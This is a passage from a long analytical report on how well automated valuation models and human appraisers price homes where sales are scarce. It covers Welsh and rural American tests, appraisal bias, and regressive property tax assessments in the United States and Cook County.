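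The coordinate model in effect assumes that a place without sales is worth what the nearest places with sales are worth, while the embedding model assumes that places with similar images and amenity counts have similar prices. The embedding model would miss any influence on prices near the border that these data don't reflect. Holvoet and colleagues had no prices for the three departments, so they could judge the pattern of the predictions but not whether their levels were right. The embedding network's training data also included images and amenities from the region, so only the pricing model was trained without data from there.

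Where prices were available, the best embedding improved boosted trees modestly. On a random fifth of the sales, it reduced their mean squared error, measured on the logarithm of price, from 0.1415 to 0.1310, about 7 percent. It reduced an additive model's error by 25 percent and a linear model's by 21 percent, but both remained less accurate than boosted trees with plain coordinates. Another embedding, from a global model called AlphaEarth, raised the boosted trees' error to 0.1754. An analyst with no local prices would have trouble noticing that an embedding had made a model worse.

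A test that held out whole areas with known prices would be more informative. Holvoet and colleagues ran a similar test on Belgian flood insurance claims, removing all records for a fifth of the postal codes at a time and predicting them from the rest. Embeddings reduced the boosted trees' error measure by about 2 percent. This gives only weak support for using embeddings across three departments with no recorded sales, because the test used flood claims instead of house prices and a removed postal code usually still had neighbors in the training data.

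### What a guarantee has to assume

No one can prove from the sales alone that any of these methods' estimates for the large house is right. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) note in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that there is no information where there are no data, so any statistical guarantee there needs a further assumption. Flexible models such as neural networks assume very little about how the data arose, which helps them predict within the range of the data but makes their predictions outside it arbitrary.

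Even under a strong assumption about a curve's shape, predictions far from the data may differ widely. Suppose another curve stays within €5,000 of the straight line at every size from 80 to 200 square meters. If that curve is also a straight line, the two can differ by at most about €22,000 at 400 square meters. If it may be a quadratic, they can differ by €183,000, and if it may be a cubic, by almost €1.6 million. These limits come from a classical result about Chebyshev polynomials, which grow faster outside an interval than any other polynomial of the same degree and the same maximum size within it. Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Extrapolation Bounds for Sparse Fourier Sums*, proves a comparable limit for functions made of a fixed number of waves, where the worst-case error can also grow exponentially with the number of waves. Zhang notes that, for model classes in general, a small error inside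 the training interval does not limit the error outside it.

In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) assume that the slope of a relationship outside the data stays within the range of slopes found inside it. This is a weaker assumption than a fixed formula, but it still limits the possible predictions. Suppose each extra square meter adds between €1,500 and €2,500 across the observed sizes, and a home of 200 square meters is worth €450,000. Then a home of 250 square meters must be worth between €525,000 and €575,000, and one of 400 square meters between €750,000 and €950,000. The range widens with distance from the data, and once the slopes are known, more sales at the observed sizes do not narrow it. If the observed slope were exactly €2,000 everywhere, the only possible value for the 400-square-meter home would be €850,000, the same as the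 line's prediction. The tree's prediction of €430,000 is too low in either case.

Property prices can also break this assumption. Hurley and Sweeney found that in Dublin the price per square meter falls as homes get larger, up to about 150 square meters, levels off at around 200, and rises at about 300. Most of the 88 homes between 250 and 400 square meters were large Georgian or Victorian houses in very affluent areas. If the data had included no sales above 200 square meters, every observed slope would have been downward or flat, and the bounds would have ruled out the rise. Large houses in that market are a different kind of property from small ones, and floor area alone does not measure the difference.

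Assumptions can also be about how the data arose rather than the shape of the fitted curve. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) uses this distinction to separate its own approach from others. The clearest case is a known physical law. In *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026) studied the fuel use of cargo ships, whose engine power rises with the cube of speed in standard engineering calculations. All the models they estimated predicted total fuel use to within a few percent, but the pure machine learning models predicted almost no change in fuel use when bulk carriers slowed down. Slower sailing therefore paid for itself under the engineering calculation but not under those models. Extrapolation explained only a small part of the flat response, so a model that is accurate on ordinary cases can still mispredict the effect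 of a change, even close to the data.

Some models of fuel use keep the engineering response to speed by using machine learning to correct only the overall level of fuel use, without giving it speed as an input. A property model could similarly combine a fixed rule for floor area with a flexible correction for everything else, but house prices have no equivalent of the cube law relating fuel use to speed. The closest substitute may be the cost approach that appraisers use on tribal lands. A buyer has little reason to pay much more for a house than it would cost to buy similar land and build one. Where land is available, this gives a rough upper limit for the price of the 400-square-meter house. It gives no lower limit, because a large house in a declining town can sell for far less than it cost to build.

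## How much accuracy models and human appraisers lose in thin markets

Both models and appraisers should be less accurate where few homes have sold, but the loss in accuracy is hard to measure. Researchers have tested models on rural American homes and on Welsh neighborhoods whose sales they removed from the training data. They have not tested appraisers in an equivalent way, because an American appraiser who values a home for a purchase nearly always knows the agreed price.

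### Models on rural American homes

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, holds the appraisals that lenders send to the two companies. In *AVMs and Appraisals in Rural Areas*, Bogin and Shui used these records from late 2012 to early 2016 to build AVMs for homes that appraisers had classified as rural. The sample covered 420,370 purchases at an average price of about $220,000. They trained each model on a random 80 percent of the sample and tested it on the rest.

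These models had better information than most AVMs. Their 115 inputs drew on the appraisers' reports, which grade each home's condition and construction quality. They also had a price for every home, even in Texas, which supplied 7 percent of the sample and does not make sale prices public. An AVM that relied on public records in Texas would have neither the grades nor the prices.

The table shows R², here for the logarithm of price.

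| Training data and test | Hedonic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural sales, tested on new rural homes | 0.680 | 0.676 | 0.722 |
| Rural sales, tested on the training homes | 0.680 | 0.675 | 0.944 |
| Rural sales plus half as many urban ones, tested on rural homes | 0.668 | 0.652 | 0.899 |
| Rural sales plus as many urban ones, tested on rural homes | 0.654 | 0.644 | 0.897 |
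| Rural sales with only basic features | 0.471 | 0.470 | 0.487 |
| Urban sales, tested on urban homes | 0.638 | 0.637 | 0.892 |

The random forest was slightly more accurate than the other models on new rural homes. Its root mean squared error corresponds to a factor of about 1.35, compared with 1.38 for the hedonic regression, so the forest could easily value a $200,000 house at $149,000 or $269,000. Boosted trees, which Cook County prefers, did no better than the regression. Bogin and Shui recommended the regression to anyone short of computing power because the forest took more than 48 hours on their machine.

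The forest's R² fell from 0.944 on its training homes to 0.722 on new ones. Bogin and Shui call this overfitting, meaning that the model fit quirks of individual sales that did not recur in others. The forest was still the most accurate model on new homes, so the drop mainly shows that a forest's fit to its training data is a poor guide to its accuracy on new data.

Adding urban sales to the training data raised the random forest's R² on rural homes to 0.90 but made every other model slightly worse. Bogin and Shui suggest that the forest benefits from a larger sample and can learn which patterns differ between urban and rural areas. Even with a separate urban adjustment for every feature, the regression's R² reached only 0.676.

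A simpler explanation may be that Bogin and Shui combined the rural and urban sales and then split them afresh, which would have put about four-fifths of the original rural test homes in the training data. The forest would have scored about 0.944 on those homes and 0.722 on the others, for an average of 0.899, which is the figure in the table. The same calculation gives a root mean squared error of 0.179, which also matches. A fresh split would explain why only the forest improved, because the other models do equally well on training homes and new ones. Bogin and Shui write that they added the urban sales to the existing rural training set, which would rule this out, so the match may be a coincidence. But it is close enough that someone should repeat the test before relying on urban sales to fix a rural model.

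It is also unclear whether models are less accurate in rural areas than in cities. The regression did worse on urban homes than on rural ones (root mean squared error of 0.346 compared with 0.319), perhaps because a national equation does not capture how sharply city prices change from one neighborhood to the next. The forest did much better on urban homes, but its urban R² of 0.892 is close to the suspicious 0.899 and may have the same problem. In Ireland, by contrast, O'Donovan and colleagues' additive model was less accurate in rural areas than in Dublin.

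Every model performed worse when Bogin and Shui kept only the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and stories, the home's age, the state and the year of the most recent sale. The regression's R² fell from 0.680 to 0.471, and the forest lost nearly all its advantage. Most public records provide more detail than this, usually including floor area. Still, the result suggests that a flexible model needs detailed features as well as many sales.

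### Nine Welsh areas with every sale removed

In March 2026 the Welsh Government published tests by seven organizations. Drakeford (2026), the finance secretary at the time, presented them as research into a possible land value tax. Such a tax requires valuing land without its buildings, but land rarely sells on its own. Alma Economics' *Testing Land Valuation Methodologies* (2026) found just 141 land-only sales in Wales in five years. Alma therefore estimated the price of a standard property in each area and multiplied it by the land's estimated share.

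Tesseract Academy's *Testing Land Valuation Methodologies* contains the hardest test of the models. The Academy removed all 9,606 sales in nine small census areas and trained its models on about 1.45 million sales from the rest of Wales between 1995 and 2024. This is similar to valuing homes in a place with no recorded sales.

It compared five designs:

- a hedonic regression that combined separate equations for each property type
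- boosted trees
- an automated version of the appraiser's method, which looked for similar sales elsewhere
- a replacement-cost formula, based on the appraiser's cost approach
- a group of four language-model agents

The agents played a chartered valuer, a property developer, an environmental economist and a community representative. Each received the home's features, some comparable sales and the regression's estimate, and the system averaged their answers. The table gives R² within each area for the regression, the trees and the agents.

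| Area | Sales tested | Average price | Regression | Boosted trees | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powys | 867 | £149,000 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Bridgend | 1,019 | £133,000 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Monmouthshire | 967 | £246,000 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Ceredigion | 466 | £156,000 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Gwynedd | 807 | £100,000 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Pembrokeshire | 506 | £178,000 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
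| Flintshire | 1,091 | £185,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Rhondda Cynon Taf | 585 | £151,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Cardiff | 3,298 | £374,000 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Boosted trees performed best overall, with an average R² of 0.28 across the areas, compared with 0.26 for the regression and 0.16 for the language models. Their estimates were within 20 percent of the sale price for 43 percent of homes, compared with 36 percent for the regression and 29 percent for the language models.

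All three did best in rural Powys and worst or nearly worst in Cardiff. Tesseract Academy attributes this to the uniform housing in Powys and the mixture in Cardiff Bay, where small flats at £150,000 stand near penthouses at £2 million or more. A model can value homes in an area it wasn't trained on if they resemble homes in its training data, so it doesn't necessarily lack relevant data for a remote area.

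However, a few extreme sales probably distort the Cardiff result. The comparables method had an average error there of £282,000 and a root mean squared error of £1.67 million. Both figures can be right only if at least one error exceeded £9.8 million. A sale with an error that large is more likely to be of a whole block or a commercial building than of a home. One such sale can pull R² close to zero even if a model values ordinary flats well.

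Cardiff looks less unusual when error is measured as a share of the average price. The boosted trees' average error was about 44 percent of the average price in Cardiff, 42 percent in Gwynedd, 29 percent in Powys and 26 percent in Bridgend. By this measure, the model did nearly as badly in Gwynedd as in Cardiff, even though its R² was much higher in Gwynedd.

The Academy also notes that Cardiff had the most sales and the worst fit, and concludes that a large sample does not guarantee accuracy. But the sales it counted were test sales, which the models never saw during training, so the comparison cannot show how turnover, the rate at which homes sell, affects accuracy.

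The automated comparables method had a negative R² in eight of the nine areas, which means it did worse than giving every home the area's average price. In Powys its R² was −15.6, although its average error was only about twice that of the boosted trees, so a few enormous errors must account for most of the low R². An appraiser would probably have immediately rejected the comparables that produced those errors.

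The replacement-cost formula had a negative R² everywhere. It assumed the same building cost, £1,733 per square meter, and the same land value, £2,196 per square meter, throughout Wales. In the Gwynedd area, where the average price was £100,000, its estimates were about £87,000 too high on average. Appraisers who use the cost approach can look up local land values and building costs, so this result is stronger evidence against a national formula than against the cost approach itself.

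The language models did worse than the regression estimate they started from in eight of the nine areas, and took more than five hours to do what the other models did in two minutes. The Academy concludes that language models without training on local sales cannot compete with statistical models. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the Academy tested only Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2024, and much stronger ones now exist.

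Errors also varied by property type. The comparables method, the cost formula and the language models had average errors of £90,000 to £115,000 on detached houses, and £50,000 to £88,000 on semi-detached houses, terraced houses and flats. Detached houses usually cost more, so their errors may not be larger as a percentage of price. But plot sizes vary more among detached houses, and the models had no data on plot size.

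The median error was around 40 percent for residential property and more than four times that for non-residential property. Only 12.5 percent of non-residential estimates came within 20 percent of the price, compared with about a third of residential ones. Many of the properties classed as non-residential were homes in farming or commercial areas, so these figures may not describe shops and factories well. Models also have few sales of shops and factories to learn from. Alma Economics counted about 2,000 non-residential sales between 2019 and 2025, with none in 68 percent of the small census areas.

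### Whether the models are good enough to use

Tesseract Academy judged that none of its models was accurate or consistent enough for formal valuation or taxation across Wales. It recommended automated values where the training data represent the local market well, human review in mixed areas, and human valuation alone in places like Cardiff Bay. In *Testing Land Valuation Methodologies*, ap Gwilym, Gepp and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about three other models. They argued that better data would improve accuracy more than a change of method. Their models gave similar results for which parts of Wales had the most expensive land, but their estimates of its price differed more.

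Alma had high confidence in its values for residential property, medium confidence in those for non-residential property and low confidence in those for land. Its high confidence in residential values does not contradict the Academy's conclusion, because Alma estimated the price of a standard home in each area, while the Academy predicted individual sale prices, which vary much more.

The British government still plans to use a model for the council tax revaluation in Wales. The Valuation Office Agency expects the model to cut the cost of the revaluation by a third and free its valuers for the homes that need them most. This is less risky than the Academy's test suggests because the agency does not have to discard local sales, only has to put each home in the right tax band, and can have its staff value difficult homes by hand.

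A Gaussian Markov random field, which pulls each area's estimate toward those of its neighbors, did best in the agency's tests. The Academy doubted that such smoothing would help, because it found almost no relationship between errors on homes within two kilometers of each other. But its measure is sensitive to extreme values, so the same few large sales may have hidden a relationship.

### Appraisers who already know the price

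Bogin and Shui built their models because they doubted rural appraisals. About 25 percent of rural appraisals exceeded the contract price by more than 5 percent, compared with 12.7 percent of urban ones. They attribute the difference to upward bias, which can arise because a low appraisal may cause a sale to fall through. Appraisers also have some freedom in choosing, adjusting and weighting comparable sales, and these choices matter more when the comparables differ more.

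Greater uncertainty alone could produce the same difference. Suppose appraisers form honest estimates that scatter around the contract price in a bell curve, then raise any low estimate to match the price. The share of appraisals more than 5 percent above the price would be 12.7 percent if the honest estimates had a standard deviation of 4.4 percent, and 25 percent if the standard deviation were 7.4 percent. Rural appraisers may therefore be less certain than urban ones but no more willing to inflate a value.

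In *Home Purchase Appraisals in Minority Neighborhoods*, Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues (2024) found that 63 percent of a later sample of 7.5 million appraisals exceeded the contract price, 29 percent equaled it and 8 percent fell below it. If appraisals were scattered symmetrically around the contract price, only half would exceed it, so there is probably some upward bias too.

Appraisers also can't be compared fairly with models, because they usually know the contract price. They had seen it in more than 99 percent of the cases that Grodzicki and colleagues studied, while Bogin and Shui's random forest made its estimates without it. If rural appraisals fall below the contract price as rarely as appraisals in general do, about two-thirds of them come within 5 percent of it. Only about 13 percent of the random forest's estimates would come that close if its errors followed a bell curve.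 Under the European AVM Alliance's rule on blind testing, accuracy achieved by knowing the price would not count for an AVM.

The Welsh program did not fill this gap. The Valuation Office Agency's *Valuation Report for Powys and Cardiff LSOAs* (2025) gives a professional valuer's highest and lowest notional values for several types of land, but these rest on hypothetical assumptions, so nobody can test them against actual sales the way the Academy tested its models.

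### How few sales can reduce lending

William Lang and Leonard Nakamura argued in *A Model of Redlining* (1993) that a thin market can be self-perpetuating. Where few homes have sold, appraisals are less certain, so lenders ask for larger down payments or refuse loans. Fewer people can then buy, which leaves even fewer sales for later appraisals. Each sale helps later buyers by providing a price for comparison, but the people involved in it have no reason to consider that benefit. Two neighborhoods with similar homes and residents could therefore end up with very different amounts of lending.

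The formula for averaging comparable sales can be used to roughly estimate this effect. If price noise is 10 percent, a lender who subtracts two typical errors from the estimate would lend about 80 percent of the value with 25 comparable sales and 72 percent with only one, so the buyer's down payment would rise from 20 percent to 28 percent.

With four sales, the down payment would be about 22 percent, so the effect is small unless sales are very scarce. The effect would be larger where homes vary more. If the noise were 20 percent, the down payment would rise from about 41 percent with 25 sales to 57 percent with one.

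An AVM could weaken this cycle by learning from sales elsewhere, but only if its estimates and stated confidence are reliable in the thin market. If it reported the same uncertainty everywhere, lenders would unknowingly take more risk in thin markets.

### Local knowledge and low appraisals

Grodzicki and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that information changes appraisals. They studied appraisals between 2015 and 2019 that came in below the contract price, with an average shortfall of about 5 percent of that price. Lenders base the loan on the lower of the two figures, so after a low appraisal the buyer may have to find more cash or renegotiate.

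Low appraisals were about 65 percent more common in neighborhoods where half the residents were African American than in those with no African American residents. The difference fell to 23 percent after Grodzicki and colleagues controlled for the home, the comparable sales, the neighborhood, the local market and the individual appraiser.

Something they could not observe, such as an expected fall in local prices, might still explain the difference. They therefore used each neighborhood's racial makeup in 1970 to predict its makeup today, and measured the effect of only the predicted part. This gave a difference of 13.3 percent, or 1.1 percentage points on an average rate of 8.3 percent. The method assumes that, given the controls, the 1970 makeup affects today's appraisals only through today's makeup. This assumption could be wrong if past segregation left other lasting differences that appraisers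 take into account.

The effect depended on how much the appraiser could know about the area. The table shows how many percentage points a 50-point rise in the African American share added to the rate of low appraisals.

| Measure of information | At or below the median | Above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisals in the neighborhood in the previous quarter (median 14) | 1.25 | 0.40 |
| The appraiser's earlier appraisals in the neighborhood (median 1) | 1.25 | 0.50 |
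| The appraiser's earlier appraisals anywhere (median 215) | 1.20 | 1.05 |

Local experience and recent local appraisals made a large difference, while general experience made almost none. Grodzicki and colleagues conclude that appraisers who lack local information use race as a substitute for it, which economists call statistical discrimination. If appraisers simply valued homes in Black neighborhoods less, knowing the area better should not have changed their appraisals so much.

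It is less certain that the effect disappears altogether in busy neighborhoods. The estimate there is 0.40, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 1.3, which includes the 1.25 found in quieter neighborhoods. The difference between the two estimates is statistically clearer. Busy neighborhoods may also differ from quiet ones in ways the controls missed, but the similar result for an appraiser's own local experience makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

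A Gaussian process similarly returns to an average when it has no nearby sales. The less local evidence there is, the more both the appraiser's and the model's estimates depend on prior assumptions. An appraiser's twenty years of experience elsewhere may do little to correct a wrong assumption about one neighborhood.

### Too few sales, or too little known about each home

Bogin and Shui's results suggest that much of the error in thin markets comes from price noise rather than from too few training sales. Their regression was as accurate on new homes as on its training homes, so more sales of the same kind would hardly have improved it. When they removed most of the features but kept the same 336,216 training sales, the variance of its errors rose by 65 percent. All of that increase is price noise, because it came from missing information about the homes.

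However, the random forest reduced the error variance by 13 percent with the same sales and features, so part of the regression's remaining error came from the rigid form of its equation rather than from noise. A model with more detailed local effects might reduce the error further, but it would need more local sales.

Tesseract Academy also blames missing information. It had floor areas for only 38 percent of sales and no records of renovation, parking or interior condition. It cites the errors of three quite different models, which had correlations of at least 0.98, suggesting that all three were inaccurate on the same homes. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a few extreme sales could produce a correlation that high by themselves. If a building sells for £10 million and every model values it below £1 million, for example, all the models have errors above £9 million.

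The Academy measured errors in nine areas after removing all their sales, but did not report errors for the same homes with the other local sales restored. The difference between the two sets of errors would show how much accuracy was lost because local sales were missing, rather than because prices are noisy.

A fuller version would start in a market with plenty of sales, such as Chicago or Dublin. Researchers would set aside a fixed group of test homes, then retrain the model with fewer and fewer of the other sales nearby, perhaps keeping all of them at first, then a quarter, then 5 percent, then none. The test homes, their prices and their recorded features would stay the same, so the price noise would too, and any increase in error would come from model ignorance.

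They could then compare the thinned city with a real rural market that had the same number of sales. Suppose a city model's typical error rose from 10 percent to 11.2 percent when only four comparable sales remained, while a rural model with four sales had an error of 20 percent. The lack of sales would explain only a small part of the rural model's higher error. By the averaging formula, unlimited sales would reduce that error only to 17.9 percent. Reducing it further would require better information about each home.

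The deletions would have to resemble real scarcity. Removing sales at random leaves a representative sample, but in a real thin market the few homes that sell may be unusual. Researchers could also delete whole neighborhoods, or every large house, to test each kind of shortage separately.

The same design would test appraisers fairly, which has not yet been done. Researchers could hide the contract price, give each appraiser a file with some of the comparable sales removed, and ask for a value and a range. Some appraisers could visit the home while others worked only from the records. If those who visited lost less accuracy than the model as more sales were removed, that would support the valuers' claim that an unusual home needs a person to value it.

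## Why cheap homes are valued too high and expensive homes too low

Models tend to value cheap homes too high and expensive homes too low. The accuracy figures so far mostly don't show this because they ignore the direction of the errors. The main cause is shrinkage toward the average. A model with incomplete information makes smaller errors overall if its estimates vary less than true values do. The best evidence comes from the American property tax, because assessors have to value every home, including those that a lender's model would decline to value. However, researchers can check the valuations only of homes that sell.

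### The pull toward the average

Suppose ten homes have identical records. Five are run-down and sell for $200,000, five are renovated and sell for $400,000, and the records do not mention condition. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is $300,000 for all ten. It is right on average, but 50 percent too high for the run-down homes and 25 percent too low for the renovated ones. *Reassessing the Property Tax* (Berry, 2021) describes the extreme case, in which an assessor who knew nothing about the unsold homes could do no better than value each at the average sale price.

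Most models know more than that, so their estimates move only part of the way to the average:

average estimate = m + k(v − m)

Here m is the average value of all homes, v is the value of the homes in question and k is a shrinkage factor between 0 and 1. With an average of $300,000 and a factor of 0.8, the results are:

| True value | Average estimate | Error | Estimate divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|
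| $100,000 | $140,000 | +40% | 1.40 |
| $300,000 | $300,000 | 0% | 1.00 |
| $500,000 | $460,000 | −8% | 0.92 |

The two outer homes have the same error in dollars, but as a percentage the cheap home's error is five times as large.

When a least-squares regression's estimates are compared with the prices it was trained on, k equals R². Even when it is fitted correctly, a model with an R² of 0.8 therefore gives estimates that are, on average, only 0.8 times as far from the mean price as the actual prices are. Homes it values at $140,000 sell for $140,000 on average. But homes that sell for $100,000 are usually cheap partly for reasons missing from the records, so their estimates tend to be too high.

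Shrinkage also depends on the number of nearby sales. Suppose home values vary about as much between neighborhoods as within them. The best estimate of a neighborhood's average value then gives the average of its n sales a weight of n/(n + 1) and the county average the remaining 1/(n + 1). If homes average $100,000 in the neighborhood and $300,000 in the county, the estimate will typically be $200,000 with one sale, $140,000 with four and $108,000 with twenty-five. Only this part of the shrinkage comes from model ignorance, so more sales would not help with the ten homes that have identical records.

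This average may be local. In New Trier, a wealthy township north of Chicago, the average sale price in 2021 was about $1.2 million, compared with about $400,000 for Cook County as a whole. The Cook County Assessor's Office warns that its model is more likely to overvalue the cheaper homes in New Trier, because few have sold, and to undervalue the more expensive homes in low-priced areas. The model could therefore overvalue a $400,000 house in New Trier and undervalue a house worth the same amount in a poor township.

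### How assessors measure it

A property tax is supposed to take the same percentage of every home's value. If the owners of the three homes in the table owed $9,000 in total, the owner of the cheapest should pay $1,000 but would pay $1,400 based on its assessment. The owner of the most expensive would pay $4,600 instead of $5,000. Assessors call this pattern vertical inequity, and they call assessments regressive when cheap homes have higher ratios of assessment to sale price than expensive ones. They use three main statistics to check these ratios.

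The coefficient of dispersion (COD) is the average distance of the ratios from their median, as a percentage of the median. For the three homes, the distances are 0.40, 0 and 0.08, so the COD is 16. The COD measures how uneven the assessments are, but not which owners benefit. It would still be 16 if the cheap home had a ratio of 0.92 and the expensive one had a ratio of 1.40.

The price-related differential (PRD) does depend on direction. It is the plain average of the ratios divided by the ratio of the average assessment to the average price. The three ratios average 1.107, and the average assessment and average price are both $300,000, so the PRD is also 1.107. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) applies the threshold of the IAAO, the assessors' professional body, which treats a PRD above 1.03 as regressive. A model of these three homes would need a shrinkage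 factor of at least 0.94 to keep the PRD from exceeding 1.03. The requirement would be looser in most real markets, which have more homes near the average price.

The price-related bias (PRB) is a regression estimate of how much the ratio changes, relative to the median ratio, when a home's value doubles. To approximate value, the regression averages the sale price and the assessment, after adjusting the assessment for the median ratio. For the three homes, the PRB is about −0.25, so the ratio falls by about 25 percent of the median each time value doubles.

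The IAAO's *Assessment Tools and Techniques* warns that a few high-priced sales can distort the PRD, and that the PRB may indicate regressivity where there is none.

### Regressive assessments across the United States

Berry compared assessments with prices for 26 million home sales between 2007 and 2016, in about 2,600 counties. The study left out California, which reassesses homes when they sell, and excluded foreclosures and sales between relatives. Its main regression was

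ln(A/P) = α + β ln(P)

where A is the assessment, P is the sale price and α varies by jurisdiction and year. If assessments were proportional to prices, β would be zero. Berry estimated it at −0.34 within counties, which means that a home selling for twice as much had a ratio about 21 percent lower. The cheapest tenth of homes in a jurisdiction paid, on average, more than twice the tax rate of the most expensive tenth.

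Chicago had 1,015 home sales at exactly $100,000 over the period, and their assessments implied an average market value of $151,585. For the 149 homes that sold for exactly $1 million, the average implied value was $647,030. A straight line through these two points corresponds to a shrinkage factor of 0.55 and an average of about $215,000.

A separate regression of sale prices on assessments, run county by county, had an average R² of only 0.46. If assessments shrank toward the county average by that factor, a $100,000 home in a county with an average of $300,000 would be assessed at $208,000, and a $500,000 home at $392,000. The cheap home's effective tax rate would be about 2.7 times the expensive one's, so shrinkage alone could produce a gap as large as the one Berry found.

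The pattern has persisted. Smith and colleagues found regressive assessments in 98 percent of the 2,844 counties they studied, using sales from 2018 to 2023. In *Your House Is Worth More Than They Think*, Schleicher (2025) calls the problem almost universal.

Most of these assessments did not come from AVMs. In a 2019 survey of assessors that Smith and colleagues cite, only 16 percent of offices used one, though the respondents were not a representative sample. The others mostly used either tables of standard values for features or comparable sales that staff chose by hand. These methods value a home by the average of homes that look similar on paper, so they should produce shrinkage too. The national results show how common the pattern is, but not how large it would be if every county had a good AVM.

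Assessments are also regressive for reasons other than shrinkage. In Detroit, assessments failed to keep up with the fall in prices during the Great Recession. By 2010, homes in the cheapest fifth of sales sold for an average of $1,700 but were assessed at an average of $41,000, a gap too large for any plausible amount of shrinkage to explain. The economist Amornsiripanitch attributes 60 percent of the regressivity left after other explanations to valuation methods that ignore features buyers pay for, and 40 percent to infrequent reappraisal. Berry found no significant difference in regressivity between states that cap annual increases in assessments and states that do not. Between 2011 and 2016, appeals made Cook County's already regressive assessments slightly more regressive because owners of expensive homes appealed more often.

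### Noise that looks like unfairness

Some of the apparent regressivity comes from the test itself. Berry describes two identical houses, each worth $100,000. One sells for $105,000 because the seller bargains well, and the other for $95,000 because the buyer does. An assessor who correctly values both at $100,000 seems to have undervalued the house that sold for more and overvalued the one that sold for less.

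This objection applies only to the randomness of individual deals, not to price differences caused by features missing from the data. An assessor who does not know that a kitchen is ruined really does overtax the home's owner.

*Measures of Vertical Inequality in Assessments* (McMillen and Singh, 2022) shows that regression-based measures are biased toward finding regressivity even when there is none. Reversing the regression, so that assessments predict prices, introduces the opposite bias, because errors in the assessments make them look progressive. McMillen and Singh propose supplementing the PRD with three methods that compare whole distributions of assessments instead of reducing them to one number.

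The size of this effect depends on how noisy sale prices are. If assessments equaled true market value and sale prices scattered randomly around it, the PRD would be roughly 1 plus the variance of the noise. Francke's estimate of 7 percent for transaction noise would give a PRD of about 1.005. The noise would have to reach about 17 percent for the PRD to exceed 1.03 when assessments are perfect.

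In the first of three tests of the objection, Berry ran a simulation that treated every assessment as correct and added noise to create artificial prices. With 10 percent noise, β was −0.02. The simulation matched the real data only with 35 to 40 percent noise.

The second test replaced each home's sale price with information about its census tract, a small area where one buyer's bargain barely affects overall prices. Assessment ratios were still higher in tracts with lower home values. When the regression used the tract's median sale price, the effect was about half as large as with individual prices. The share of counties that looked regressive also fell, from 97 percent with individual sale prices to 68 percent with median tract values. Berry expects the true share to lie between the two, because tract data don't capture regressivity among homes in the same tract.

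The third used 1.7 million homes that sold twice, at least three years apart. The first sale price predicted the second better than the assessment did. If the gap between assessment and price at the first sale were only luck, adding the first price to the assessment would not have improved the prediction. This agrees with Francke's finding that much of the apparent randomness in one Dutch town came from lasting differences between houses.

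Together the tests rule out bargaining luck as the main explanation for the national pattern, but it could still mislead an analyst who studies one neighborhood of similar houses. If prices there vary by only 20 percent, 7 percent noise would account for about an eighth of the variance in price and produce a β of about −0.12 even with perfect assessments.

### Neighborhoods and race

A model can understate price differences between neighborhoods even if its data on each house are accurate. If identical houses sell for $150,000 on one side of a town and $250,000 on the other, a model that ignores location will value both at $200,000. Owners on the cheaper side then pay a third too much property tax, and owners on the other side pay a fifth too little.

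Avenancio-León and Howard (2022), in *The Assessment Gap*, found that this affects racial groups unequally. Their data, described in an earlier version of the paper, cover 118 million homes and 75,000 taxing entities. Among homeowners who faced the same tax rates and received the same public services, Black and Hispanic residents bore a tax burden 10 to 13 percent higher. The Minneapolis Fed's *Yet another source of inequality* puts the extra cost at $300 to $390 a year. Just over half the gap arose between neighborhoods, because assessments were less sensitive than market prices to neighborhood characteristics. Racial differences in how often owners appealed, and in the results of those appeals, also contributed.

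According to Berry, Amornsiripanitch found that African Americans' homes were not overassessed on average after controlling for price. Shrinkage raises the assessments of cheap homes regardless of who owns them, so comparing homes of equal price removes much of the effect. Black homeowners still pay more tax relative to their homes' value if they are more likely to own cheap homes. The size of percentage errors in majority-Black neighborhoods is a separate question.

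In mortgage lending, the same errors make it harder to borrow against an expensive home and easier to borrow against a cheap one, though the buyer of a cheap home may end up owing more than the home is worth.

### Cook County's model and its results

Cook County's boosted-tree model is probably the best-documented attempt to reduce regressivity. The Cook County Assessor's Office checks the COD, PRD and PRB on its test sales, and since 2024 has also used another index of regressivity. The office says over 90 percent of homes sell for between $50,000 and $2.5 million, and too few sell outside that range to train the model well.

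The office also warns that models tend to smooth over sharp drops in price, such as those near the University of Chicago, where houses worth millions stand a few blocks from much cheaper ones. The model may greatly overvalue a run-down mansion because it lacks useful data on condition.

The results have nevertheless improved. *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi's Reforms* (2025), from the Cook County Assessor's Office, describes an evaluation of assessments from 2019 to 2024 by Christopher Berry, who wrote the national study. It reports that owners of the cheapest 70 percent of homes paid $1.9 billion less in tax than they would have under the previous system, and that all properties were within 10 percent of their correct share. The 10 percent claim can only refer to averages for groups of homes, since transaction noise alone would put some assessments more than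 10 percent away from the sale price.

Smith and colleagues report that the county now meets industry standards for uniformity, in an evaluation that the office did not commission or fund. But the new administration changed more than the model, so comparing it with the previous administration cannot show how much of the improvement came from the tree-based model.

The Real Deal's *Kaegi credited with fixes to unfair tax system, but accuracy lags* (2025) reports that homes are still underassessed. Underassessment does not necessarily make the tax regressive, because if every assessment were 10 percent too low, each home's share of the total would be unchanged.

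Errors in the records are more harmful, because they affect some homes and not others. The Illinois Answers Project and the Chicago Tribune found an $843,000 farmhouse, built in 2021, that the county still listed as vacant land worth $44,280. The owner's tax bill was $750. A better model would not fix this error, because it would still value the property as vacant land. In its *Chicago Reassessment Report 2024* (2025), the Cook County Assessor's Office says the key to more improvement is better data on homes' characteristics, along with further progress in modeling.

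### What it costs to undo the shrinkage

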